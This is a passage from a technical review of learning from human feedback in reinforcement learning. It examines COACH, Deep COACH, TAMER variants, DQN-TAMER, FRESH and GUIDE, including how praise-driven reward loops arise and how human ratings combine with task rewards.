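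Under these conditions, crediting later feedback to an earlier action through the trace adds noise but no bias, because the advantages of later actions average to zero by definition when an agent samples its actions. Shah, Halpern and colleagues prove this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They also point out that COACH ignores the discount factor γ, which can lead to a poor policy when feedback is a plain reward for each step. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, which means γ must be above 0.6, but COACH always behaves as if γ were 1.

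The corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step *t* of an episode by γ^*t*. That makes sense for short episodes, but in a continuous session with γ = 0.99, feedback after 500 steps would be reduced to less than 1 per cent of its original value.

Shah and colleagues also prove that E-COACH converges if the trainer gives 1 for every action that matches a target policy and 0 for all others. The proof assumes that the agent can keep collecting feedback forever. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent can collect more by stepping away from the goal and back toward it forever than by finishing. The same loop arises when an agent adds up praise as reward. Despite this gap in the proof, E-COACH learned well from such feedback in their 10 by 10 grid.

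### Feedback that suits one method and not another

Because each method makes its own assumption about feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues compared them using three kinds of simulated trainers. The agent had to cross an 8 by 5 grid to a goal worth +5, and the direct route led through six cells that each deducted a point. Each combination of method and trainer ran 99 times, for 100 episodes each time.

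| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own points | learned well | could fail | poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Extra +1 for each correct action | failed, because it looped | best | slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage of the current policy | slow, 14% of runs still poor at the end | poor at first, 29% of runs never improved | best |

Given the right trace, COACH was the only method that worked reasonably well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did slightly better when the feedback never changed its meaning. But the simulated TAMER differed from the usual version. According to the paper, it added a share of each signal to its stored prediction without first subtracting that prediction. Under that rule, predictions keep growing with every signal, so weak praise could never lower them, although it did lower them on the TurtleBot.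 The simulated version also took random actions a fifth of the time, whereas TAMER normally takes none. The 29 per cent failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary reward model would fail.

### Deep COACH, step by step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, extended COACH to images. Until then, COACH had only worked with linear policies and hand-made features. The new version, Deep COACH, was tested in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game made of blocks. Like Deep TAMER, it uses a frozen encoder to compress the screen into 100 numbers. Deep COACH's encoder was trained as an autoencoder on 10,000 images from random play. Two small layers of at most 30 units each learn from the feedback. They output a probability for each of three actions (move forward, turn left and turn right), whereas Deep TAMER's head outputs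 predicted ratings.

At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the action probabilities, takes the most likely action, and records the probability of that action.
2. It pairs the trainer's current response, which may be silence, with the state and action from one step earlier, and adds them to the current window.
3. If the response was a signal, it keeps at most the last ten steps of the window, stores them in a replay buffer, and starts a new window. Every stored window therefore ends in a signal.
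4. It draws 16 windows at random from the buffer, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies the trace by the signal at the end of the window, and averages the results.
5. It adds a term that keeps the policy undecided, and corrects the two layers once.

The trace within a ten-step window uses λ = 0.35, so the last four steps, counting back from the most recent, have weights of 1, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. Together they account for more than 98 per cent of the total weight. It is unclear how much time these four steps cover, because Arumugam and colleagues report that the agent acted four times a second but also describe one time step as just over a second. The slower rate fits their sessions better, since 500 steps in 10 to 15 minutes works out at 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step.

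### Old feedback and a new policy

The buffer holds windows from earlier policies, while the policy gradient assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Deep COACH corrects for this with an importance ratio, the action's probability now divided by its probability when the agent took it:

e ← λe + [ π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s) ] ∇ log π_now(a | s)

If the agent turned left when the probability of doing so was 0.4, and that probability has since fallen to 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 and the old step counts half as much. If the probability has instead risen to 0.6, the step counts 1.5 times as much.

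The ratio is valid only if the agent samples its actions, so that it turns left 40 per cent of the time when the probability is 0.4. Deep COACH instead always takes the most likely action. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the theory, but accept it because a trainer can't sensibly judge an agent that keeps mixing actions at random. They argue that the update still captures the spirit of the correction. They also say that COACH itself takes the most likely action, although the published algorithm for Real-time COACH samples its actions.

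A second mismatch is harder to correct because the ratio accounts for a change in how likely an action is, but does not change the feedback signal. If a trainer praised a clumsy turn because it was better than walking into the wall, Deep COACH keeps replaying that praise after the agent has learned to turn properly. If feedback depends on the current policy, the clumsy turn should now get a zero or a "bad". Because the buffer has no size limit, Deep COACH partly brings back the problem of outdated ratings that COACH was designed to avoid.

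### Keeping the policy undecided

The term added in the last step of the procedure is entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Deep COACH rewards high entropy with a large weight of 1.5, which keeps the three action probabilities close together. At probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the best action's preference is only 0.29 above the others, whereas at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 4.6 above them, a gap about 16 times as large for criticism to overcome. When the probabilities are close, a few signals are enough to change what the agent does, so the trainer can see the feedback working. According to Arumugam and colleagues, trainers who see no effect get frustrated and are likely to give up.

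High entropy also limits the damage from a feedback signal that is mistaken or that covers actions the trainer did not mean to rate. But it only works if the agent always takes the most likely action, because an agent that sampled from probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would act almost at random.

### Two tasks in Minecraft

Both tasks took place in a 10 by 10 room with a gold block in the middle. In the first, the agent started at a random place and had to reach the block within 200 steps. In the second, it had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room for 500 steps. Two of the researchers served as trainers and ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. The comparison included Deep TAMER, with nearly the same network, and the original COACH, with a linear policy on the encoder's 100 numbers.

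| | Reaching the block | Walking around the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | reached it reliably after a few episodes | walked around steadily, with brief lapses into the middle |
| Deep TAMER | also reached it reliably after a few episodes | walked around with frequent stops; sometimes forgot the task for good |
| Linear COACH | often failed | no regular pattern |

In the second task, Deep TAMER sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlapping credit. Deep TAMER spread each signal evenly over delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds, so criticism of a left turn could also count against the right turn next to it. Deep COACH also forgot things it had learned, but almost always recovered after a few more corrections.

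Linear COACH occasionally became so certain of one action that no amount of feedback could change its choice. The researchers suspect that this comes from mapping many inputs directly to a few outputs. The shrinking corrections described above are a simpler explanation, since the linear agent evidently had no entropy term to keep it from becoming certain. If that explanation is right, the failure is weak evidence that a linear policy could not have done the task.

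The comparison with Deep TAMER has a similar weakness. Deep TAMER updated its network once for each new signal and once from the buffer at every tenth step. In 500 steps of Minecraft, it therefore made only 50 updates from the buffer, compared with 1,800 in a Bowling session. Deep COACH made nearly 500 updates in Minecraft, one at almost every step. This difference alone might explain why Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed at all. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of updates.

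Most of the feedback to Deep COACH was criticism at the start, and the trainers gave less and less of it as the agent improved. By the end of the second task they gave almost none. Arumugam and colleagues take this as a sign of policy-dependent feedback, but trainers with a fixed standard who mainly correct mistakes would also give little feedback once few mistakes were left. Feedback to Deep TAMER declined too. The trainers had also designed the method, so they knew what kind of feedback it needed. The researchers leave tests with untrained users to future work. Poole and Lee add that it is hard to say how large the improvement is, because the study used few environments and didn't compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning.

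### What a reward model can still do

A reward model can be useful even if people's ratings are not perfectly consistent. Once it has learned from enough ratings, it can predict how the trainer would rate an action in a state nobody has rated. Arumugam and colleagues concede that this makes the agent less dependent on how much feedback a person can give. If the trainer leaves after 15 minutes, the model can keep rating new behaviour, and the agent can keep learning from those ratings. The designer can also use the model to train a second agent with a different network, or combine its predictions with the environment reward.

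Deep COACH's policy network also generalises, in that it chooses actions on screens it has never seen, even after the trainer has left. But it can't evaluate a new action. Without new feedback, Deep COACH can only replay the signals about past actions stored in its buffer. MacGlashan and colleagues expect that COACH could also learn from an environment reward, which would let it keep learning without a trainer, but they did not test this.

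A reward model can also adapt to changing standards to some extent if it learns only from recent feedback. If all of that feedback refers to roughly the same policy, the model should still rank the actions correctly. However, this leaves it with even less feedback to learn from.

### Choosing between the two

COACH suits a trainer who stays for the whole session and wants the agent to respond quickly, particularly if training proceeds in stages and the trainer praises early behaviour that will later not be good enough. It also suits feedback on a whole sequence of actions, as with the TurtleBot and its lure. A reward model is better if the trainer will leave before the agent has finished learning, or if the designer wants to reuse the ratings. It is also safer with a fixed standard, such as "never touch the wall", because the meaning of a rating then doesn't depend on how well the agent is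 doing.

If it isn't clear how a trainer gives feedback, the designer can run a small version of the dog study before training. For Bowling, the designer could record a six-pin throw and show it to the trainer twice, once after a series of misses and once after a series of nine-pin throws, with other clips in between to make the repetition less obvious. A single pair of ratings could differ by chance, so the test should use several throws and vary the order. If the ratings change sign with what came before, a reward model that gives all feedback equal weight will learn from contradictory labels. If they stay the same, there is little reason to give up a reusable model. Drift over a longer session, which appears in the ratings collected for GUIDE, needs a separate check.

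## Combining human feedback with the task's own reward

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH don't use a game's score even when there is one. A trainer's ratings come quickly but contain mistakes, while the score is reliable but may come rarely and late, so the two complement each other. The simplest way to use both is to add the feedback to the score, as was done with the Pac-Man agents that paced back and forth between two squares. They failed because of how ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms add up future rewards.

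### Why praise can keep an agent from the goal

Suppose an agent can walk in a circle on which the trainer's feedback averages +0.5 a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The agent could instead reach the goal in ten steps that earn +1 each, but the episode would end there, so the return would be only 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹, or about 9.6. An agent that maximises its return will keep circling, although the trainer rated every step towards the goal twice as highly. To make the goal more attractive, the trainer would have to add more than 44 to the feedback for the last step.

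The result depends on the discount factor:

| γ | Circling forever | Ten steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |

Circling becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.93. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit. They note that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program computes the reward.

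A positive circuit requires a trainer who gives more praise than criticism somewhere along a loop, and most people do. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Over the session, 45 of them gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

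To test the effect of a longer horizon, the researchers used Sarsa(λ) to maximise the ratings predicted by the reward models of 19 Mountain Car trainers. With γ = 1, none of the 19 agents ever reached the top of the hill within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them still never did. But these people had trained myopic agents, and they might have given different feedback if they had watched the car repeat the same movements.

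In a second experiment, where the trainers did see the consequences, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest path took 19 steps. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the water five times within 300 steps. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), though each group had only 7 to 10 trainers. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

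Some trainers adapted to the discount factor. All trainers gave more praise than criticism at γ = 0, while most gave more criticism than praise at 0.99 and above. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received more praise, relative to criticism, than those that did. However, criticising everything is not a general solution, because an agent that loses a point at every step does best to end the episode as soon as possible. Crashing after three steps is then better than reaching the goal after ten.

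### Who has to look ahead

A myopic agent escapes the trap because it never adds ratings up. At each step it compares +1 with +0.5 and walks towards the goal. But the trainer has to supply all the foresight. The agent learns which action the trainer prefers in each situation but not what the actions are for, so the trainer has to micromanage it, as Knox and Stone put it.

They also made a long horizon work by letting the task continue. When the robot reached the water, it moved back to the start and could go on collecting praise. In the example above, repeating the ten good steps forever is worth 100, twice as much as circling. With this change, robots with γ = 0.99 succeeded about as often as myopic ones. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 that mastered the task, 18 could also reach the water from all ten cells off the usual path. When an obstacle blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found a way around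 it, but no robot with γ below 0.9 did.

These robots had an exact model of where each action would lead, and they recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. That is impossible when the states are images, so Knox and Stone also tried a planner that only looks ahead from the robot's current position. Robots using this planner took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the others. The researchers suspect that praise raises the estimated value of familiar cells while distant ones keep their initial value of zero, so the robot stays where it is. They recommend myopic learning for current applications.

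That recommendation applies to agents that learn only from the trainer. If the task also has a score, the agent can keep its long horizon for the score and treat the ratings as immediate advice.

### Four ways to use a reward model

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways for an agent to learn from both. ("MDP reward" is their term for the environment reward.) In each case, a person had already trained a TAMER agent, and a new agent then learned from the score with the help of the finished reward model, *Ĥ*. Four of the methods worked well. *R* is the environment reward, and β sets how much influence the trainer's model has:

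| Method | How the agent uses the reward model |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | It learns from R + βĤ instead of R |
| Q augmentation | It uses Q + βĤ instead of Q, both to choose actions and to learn |
| Action biasing | It uses Q + βĤ to choose actions, but learns Q from the score alone |
| Control sharing | With probability β it takes the action that Ĥ rates highest; otherwise it chooses by Q |

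The difference between reward shaping and action biasing matters when the trainer is wrong. Suppose a Bowling agent has learned from the score that a high release knocks over six pins on average and a low one eight, but *Ĥ* predicts +1 for the high release and −1 for the low one. With β = 2, action biasing compares 6 + 2 with 8 − 2 and picks the high release. If β shrinks over time, the agent switches to the low release once β falls below 1, because its estimates of six and eight pins were correct throughout. With reward shaping, the estimates include the predicted feedback, so they remain wrong after β reaches zero, until enough new throws correct them.

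The 2010 experiments used Mountain Car and two reward models, one from an average trainer and one from the best of 19. Each agent practised for 500 episodes. Only reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing reduced the trainer's influence over time, by 2 per cent after each episode, so that it halved about every 34 episodes. With both reward models, the four methods in the table beat Sarsa(λ) alone, both in total reward and in the last 100 episodes. Action biasing earned the highest total. Of the other four methods, giving the agent *Ĥ* as an extra input feature made learning worse, and starting *Q* as a copy of *Ĥ* helped only a little.

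In Mountain Car, Sarsa(λ) on its own did best when all *Q* values started at zero, which is optimistic because every step gives a reward of −1. Actions the agent has tried therefore look worse than those it hasn't. If the model learned from the trainer's feedback steers the agent towards good actions, their values fall first, and the agent starts to avoid them. Knox and Stone got better results by starting every value at about −120, roughly the total reward of a good run.

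In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison and added a second task, Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Only action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent on every measure in both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded in Cart Pole, but with a significantly lower score. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often suggest, made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even at the best weight tested. It was also the most sensitive to a poor choice of β. Methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with what the agent learned from the score.

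The evidence comes from two small control tasks and a handful of reward models, one of which a researcher trained, but the pattern is consistent. It also makes sense, because a trainer's ratings help an agent find good actions early on, and an agent that uses them only for this purpose can still learn accurate values from the task's own reward.

Reducing β on a schedule is appropriate only if the trainer has finished giving feedback. For a trainer who may step in at any time, Knox and Stone made the influence of human feedback rise in parts of the state space where the trainer has recently given feedback and slowly decline elsewhere. The agent can then respond to a correction late in training without following old advice everywhere else.

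### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a form of reward shaping that cannot create loops. As Knox and Stone recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a fixed extra reward is certain to preserve the best policies if it is the change in some function φ of the state. This function is known as the potential, and with discounting the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

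F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The extra reward for the first step is γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀). The extra reward for the second step is discounted by γ, so it contributes γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁), and the two terms with φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is bounded and zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Circling and walking to the goal therefore earn the same extra reward, and only the score can favor one over the other. A good potential still speeds up learning, because the agent finds out at once whether a step was an improvement.

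Ordinary feedback has no such guarantee. Suppose a trainer gives +1 when the agent steps towards the goal and stays silent when it steps back. Each lap of this two-step loop earns a point. With γ = 1, the trainer would have to give −1 for every step back to cancel the praise, and the ratings would have to balance around every other loop in the task. The 35 reward models with positive circuits show that people are far from balancing their ratings this way. The balance also has to hold for the signals as the agent interprets them, so if the agent credits the wrong action, it can upset the balance even when the trainer is consistent.

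A designer can force feedback into the right form by computing a potential from the reward model. Knox and Stone tried this as one of their eight methods, with the highest predicted rating in a state as its potential:

φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a), over all actions a

Potential-based shaping had less effect than any of the other seven methods. The paper's explanation is that ratings mainly contain information about which action is better in a given state, and hardly any about which states are better. If the trainer approves of the best available action in every state, the potential φ is 1 everywhere. The extra reward is then γ − 1 at every step, which gives the agent no information.

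A potential can also depend on the action, which keeps this information. Knox and Stone state that using *Ĥ* as the potential is then equivalent to Q augmentation when there are finitely many states and actions. The more common solution is to reduce the trainer's influence over time. The agent then maximises only the score in the long run, but this doesn't guarantee how it behaves, or how much time it loses in loops, before then.

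### DQN-TAMER

DQN-TAMER, by Arakawa and colleagues, carries action biasing over to neural networks. One network learns *Q* from the environment reward, as in DQN. Another learns *Ĥ* from the trainer, as in Deep TAMER. They train separately, and the agent combines them only to choose an action:

π(s) = the action a that maximises α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

The agent is an ordinary DQN when α_h is zero and Deep TAMER when α_q is zero. Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h, the human weight, by 0.9999 after every step. At that rate α_h halves about every 6,900 steps, so it would still be 0.17 after a Bowling session of 18,000 steps.

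Whether that is fast depends on the scales of the two networks. In the Maze task described below, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps and lowers the score by 0.02 points before discounting. A perfect reward model would rate the right and wrong steps 2 points apart. If the score and the trainer's feedback favored different steps, the score would determine the agent's choice only after α_h had fallen to 0.01, which takes about 46,000 steps. The weight also falls whether or not the trainer is still there, so feedback late in training has little effect on the agent's choices. The local influence that Knox and Stone used avoids this problem.

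Arakawa and colleagues compared four agents: DQN, DQN with feedback added to the reward, Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER. In Maze, the agent had to find a goal five steps away on an 8 by 8 grid. It lost 0.01 points per step and gained 1 at the goal. It saw either its own coordinates or the eight squares around it. In Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid and deliver them to the right place. The researchers averaged 30 runs, leaving out extreme results.

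A program simulated the trainer in both tasks. It gave +1 if a move reduced the agent's distance to its target, measured in rows and columns and ignoring walls, and −1 otherwise. It gave no feedback on some moves. Its signals arrived 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the agent assumed the three delays were equally likely.

The results appear only as learning curves, but they differ clearly:

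- When feedback arrived at once, adding it to the reward helped DQN. With the delay, the benefit disappeared and the agent did no better than DQN alone.
- Less frequent feedback slowed all the agents that used it. Deep TAMER suffered most and DQN-TAMER least.
- When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving. DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the score and did best in both tasks.

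The last result is the strongest argument for using both sources, since a real trainer will also leave. The result about delay covers only a mild error in the agent's assumption. The agent assumed the wrong shape for the delay distribution but the right range, and the average delay was 0.8 steps instead of the assumed 1. DQN-TAMER was not tested with the kind of error seen in Bowling, where the gamma distribution failed because it gave almost no weight to the delays that actually occurred.

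The program's feedback was also easier to use for reward shaping than a person's would be. Steps towards and away from the goal balance around any loop in the maze, so the program's ratings add up to zero or less. An agent therefore couldn't gain reward by going in circles, as it could with most of the reward models that real people trained. The program never tired or changed its standards, and it gave the wrong rating only where a wall made a detour necessary.

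These results are weak evidence about learning from images. The trainers were simulated, the inputs were a few numbers instead of tens of thousands of pixels, and each network had a single hidden layer of 100 units. A small robot that read a person's facial expressions also learned to find its way through a real maze with DQN-TAMER, but that demonstration included no comparison. The experiments support keeping the two networks separate, but they don't show how well the network trained on human feedback would learn from a thousand key presses about a video game.

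### FRESH

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) did use images and real people. It returned to adding feedback to the reward, as GUIDE later did, but collected the feedback differently. Every 30 episodes, the trainer watches recordings of some of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, instead of watching the agent live. The trainer marks individual actions as good or bad and can do the same for states, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of a recording. Each mark is tied to a particular frame, so there is no feedback delay to estimate.

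A network learns from these marks to predict the probability that each action is the best one in a state. A "good" raises the probability of the marked action, and a "bad" shifts probability to the others. The network has ten outputs of this kind, called heads, which share their image-processing layers. Ten further heads predict whether a state is good. Each head learns from a different random sample of the marks, and the program measures confidence by how closely the heads agree. If *r*ₑ is the score, the agent's reward is

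r = rₑ + 0.2 rₐ + 0.1 rₛ

Here *r*ₐ is 1 if the agent takes the action the heads rate best, and *r*ₛ is 1 if it reaches a state they rate as good. Either term is 0 if the heads disagree too much, so the agent ignores the network's predictions about screens unlike anything the trainer has marked. An ordinary version of DQN then learns from *r*.

As printed, the confidence measure for actions depends on how the actions are numbered as well as on how much the heads disagree. It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the numbers that stand for the actions, and the Bowling agent accepts any prediction with a confidence above 0. Suppose the actions are numbered in the order Xiao and colleagues list them: nothing, up, down, bowl. If five heads vote for "up" and five for "down", the standard deviation is 0.53 and the agent accepts the prediction. If they split evenly between "nothing" and "bowl", it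 is 1.58 and the agent rejects the prediction, although the heads disagree just as much. Counting the votes for the winning action would avoid this.

FRESH also ran into loops. The trainers marked about five actions or states as bad for every one they marked as good, perhaps because the first recordings showed random play. But the extra reward is never negative, since criticism only changes which action the network prefers. An agent that collects the full 0.3 at every step earns a discounted total of 30 with γ = 0.99, while the program limits each reward from the game to 1. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for steps on which the screen hardly changed, which worked in their games but would not catch a loop in which the screen changes. They suggest that a better solution would be to turn the network's output into a potential, though the failed attempt in Mountain Car shows that a potential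 based on states alone may lose most of the trainer's feedback about actions.

The researchers tested variants of the method in Bowling. Marks on actions alone worked nearly as well as marks on both actions and states, but with marks on states alone the agent never reached a high score, which agrees with the weak result of the state-based potential. With one head instead of ten, the network had no measure of confidence, and the average score fell below a human expert's and varied more between runs. Twenty heads also did worse than ten. All these variants reused marks from earlier runs, so the results cover the effect of the network's design but not how trainers would have responded to a different agent.

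FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, 21 per cent more than the human expert, while Double DQN reached 70.5. The improvement over live feedback is much smaller, because Xiao and colleagues report an average of about 180 for Deep TAMER, which reached that level in 15 minutes of play without using the game's score. Bowling is therefore poor evidence that combining the two sources helps. The game's own reward helps a learner little there, since the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only at the end of the next turn.

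Skiing is a better test. The player steers downhill through gates, and the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. FRESH started with 5,000 marks, ten times as many as in Bowling, and averaged −4,400, the same as the human expert. An agent that followed the network's predictions without learning from the score did worse, so FRESH must have learned something from the score that it had not learned from 5,000 or more human judgements. Agent57 later surpassed human level in Skiing without a trainer, but only after billions of frames.

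## Collecting denser feedback and continuing without the trainer

In Bowling, Deep TAMER's trainers gave feedback on about one time step in 25 and stopped after 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues designed GUIDE to remedy both limits. It collects a rating at every step while the trainer is present, then replaces the trainer with a network trained to predict those ratings. Other researchers have tried to read feedback from people's faces or brain activity, so that nobody has to rate anything deliberately.

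### Hovering a mouse instead of pressing keys

A GUIDE trainer rates the agent while watching it by moving the mouse over a scale, without clicking. The pointer's position sets the rating, which can be any number from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering interrupts people less than pressing keys and lets them express degrees of approval.

*Pref-GUIDE* reports that ten consecutive ratings in the recorded data span five seconds. That is two ratings a second, or 1,200 in ten minutes, which is 2.5 times the rate of 0.8 signals a second from the Bowling trainers. The share of steps with feedback rises more, from 4 to 100 per cent, because each step also lasts longer, about half a second instead of a twentieth.

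The extra ratings also contain less information than their number suggests, because two ratings half a second apart are usually almost the same. If the trainer looks away, the pointer stays where it was and the program still records a new rating at every step. With keys, the agent can skip periods when the trainer gives no feedback, but with a hovering mouse it can't distinguish those periods from a steady judgement.

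People may also find a fine scale hard to use. Arakawa and colleagues chose binary feedback for this reason, arguing that a continuous score requires the trainer to understand the task well and measure the agent's behaviour objectively. Zhang and colleagues support their choice with two histograms from one person on one task. These show that the mouse produced a wider range of values than the keys, but they can't show whether the intermediate values meant anything.

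### GUIDE, step by step

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on their modified Bowling game and on two maze tasks. In Find Treasure, the agent sees a map of the parts of the maze it has explored so far and chooses the next point to walk to. It has 15 seconds to reach the treasure. In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch another agent that moves away by a fixed rule. At each step, the program does the following:

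1. It passes the screen images to the agent, which chooses an action. In the mazes, the input is the last three images.
2. It reads the trainer's rating from the mouse.
3. It shifts the rating back by a fixed delay and assigns it to the state and action from that moment.
4. It adds the rating, *f*, to the environment reward, so that the agent's reward is r + f.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), learns from this sum.
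6. A separate network, the stand-in model, learns to predict *f* from the state and action. One trajectory in five stays out of its training data, to show when it begins to memorise.

After ten minutes the trainer stops, and the stand-in model's prediction replaces *f* in the fourth step.

DDPG is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, such as choosing a point on a map. The agent can't compare all possible points, so one network, the actor, proposes a single action. Another network, the critic, estimates the action's value *Q*, and training adjusts the actor to propose actions with higher estimates. Because GUIDE only changes the reward, a designer could replace DDPG with another algorithm.

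Zhang and colleagues say that dense feedback makes it reasonable to assume a constant delay, and that they used the same delay for all their studies. But their settings list 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the mazes, which they chose after trying the tasks themselves. The delay is constant within a task, but a designer still has to find it for each new task.

Adding ratings to the reward with γ = 0.99 led many of Knox and Stone's agents into loops. The scoring prevents this in the mazes, where each step subtracts 1 point and success adds 10. Since a rating is at most +1, the sum of reward and rating can't be positive before the agent succeeds, so it gains nothing by walking in circles. But a trainer who rests the mouse at +1 cancels the step penalty, leaving only the discount factor to give the agent a slight reason to hurry. In a task without a step penalty, the loops could return.

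### How GUIDE differs from Deep TAMER

Deep TAMER uses its reward model to choose actions, whereas GUIDE uses its stand-in model only to supply rewards. GUIDE's critic adds up these rewards over time, so a poorly rated step can still be worth taking if it leads to higher-rated ones. The agent doesn't need the model during the first ten minutes, when the trainer's own ratings are available.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, which they call c-Deep TAMER. It has an actor like DDPG's, but the critic predicts the trainer's next rating instead of a long-term return, so the agent is still myopic. They also gave it a better optimiser and other recent improvements. It differs from GUIDE in at least four ways:

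| | c-Deep TAMER | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | separate good and bad signals | a position on a scale at every step |
| Delay in Bowling | any from 0.2 to 4 s | 2 s |
| Delay in the mazes | any from 0.2 to 1 s | 1 s |
| Environment reward | not used | added to the rating |
| Later consequences | ignored | counted, with γ = 0.99 |

The delays in the mazes seem to disadvantage c-Deep TAMER. If trainers responded about one second late, as GUIDE assumes, the action they were judging falls at the very edge of the window from 0.2 to 1 second. Most of the credit then goes to the agent's later actions, and an agent that decides twice a second would often have chosen a new destination by then.

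### Fifty trainers and three tasks

The study had 50 adult trainers, compared with the nine who trained Deep TAMER on Bowling. None had experience with the algorithms or tasks, and their only instruction was to assess how well the agent performed. The agents learned from the trainers for ten minutes, then from the stand-in model for another ten. (*Pref-GUIDE*, which reuses the data, reports five minutes of human feedback for Bowling.) In the mazes, Zhang and colleagues tested each saved agent on 100 episodes it had not seen.

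On both maze tasks, GUIDE outperformed DDPG, which had no trainer, by up to 30 percentage points and c-Deep TAMER by up to 50. These figures seem to come from only the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's lead over c-Deep TAMER was up to 40 points. The paper gives the first two figures as "percent", but they are almost certainly percentage points, since the scores are success rates and the paper gives the third figure in "points". On Bowling, all the methods performed similarly.

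The comparison with DDPG is the more informative, because the two agents differ mainly in the human feedback. It shows that untrained people can speed up learning from images. GUIDE reached the level of the ordinary algorithms in half the training time, so in a 20-minute session, ten minutes of a person's attention saved roughly ten minutes of computer time. This is worthwhile for a robot that wears out while it practises or has to be ready soon, but not for a simulated maze.

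Part of the benefit was better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents in Find Treasure were uncovering the map faster than DDPG's, though by the end both explored at a similar rate. This comparison again used only the 15 trainers with the best test results.

GUIDE's lead over c-Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because it could come from denser ratings, the environment reward, the longer horizon or a better guess at the delay. The study did not test GUIDE with two keys instead of a mouse, which would have isolated the effect of the interface. Its results support the whole system but can't show how much the denser feedback contributed.

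### Who trains well

Before the training sessions, each participant took six short tests. They had to line up a ball with a target by eye, react to a change of colour, predict the path of a moving ball, recognise a rotated shape, find a piece that fitted another, and identify a maze from a video of an agent walking through it. People who did well on these tests tended to train better agents. The two shape tests were the strongest predictors, and people with quicker reactions tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek, the fastest task.

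The strength of the relationship is unclear. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 7.522 with p = 0.001, but a correlation can't exceed 1. A misplaced decimal point would make it 0.7522, but with 50 people that would give a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller, and a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45. So at least one of the two numbers is wrong in some other way, unless the p-value is only an upper limit.

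The correlation also doesn't show that spatial ability itself makes someone a better trainer. People who concentrate well on a tedious shape test may also concentrate well when rating an agent, and people who often play video games may do well at both. The cause matters to a designer because shorter sessions might help with poor attention, while a lack of spatial ability would call for a clearer display.

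### Does the stand-in model help?

Zhang and colleagues support the stand-in model mainly by plotting its predictions on trajectories it has not seen, and they judge that it gives sensible feedback. The agents continued to train after the trainers left, but so did the DDPG agents without any feedback. Measuring the model's contribution would require continuing training twice from the same agent saved at ten minutes, once with the predicted ratings and once with the environment reward alone. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

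Like Deep TAMER's reward model, the stand-in model assumes that a state and action always get the same rating, but the reanalysis in *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that trainers' standards shifted during the sessions. Testing on the held-out trajectories doesn't rule out this problem, because they come from the same ten minutes as the rest. A low error on them shows only that the model can predict ratings of behaviour the trainer has watched. After the trainer leaves, the agent should improve and reach situations that nobody has rated. A stricter test would train the model on the first eight minutes and measure its error on the last two.

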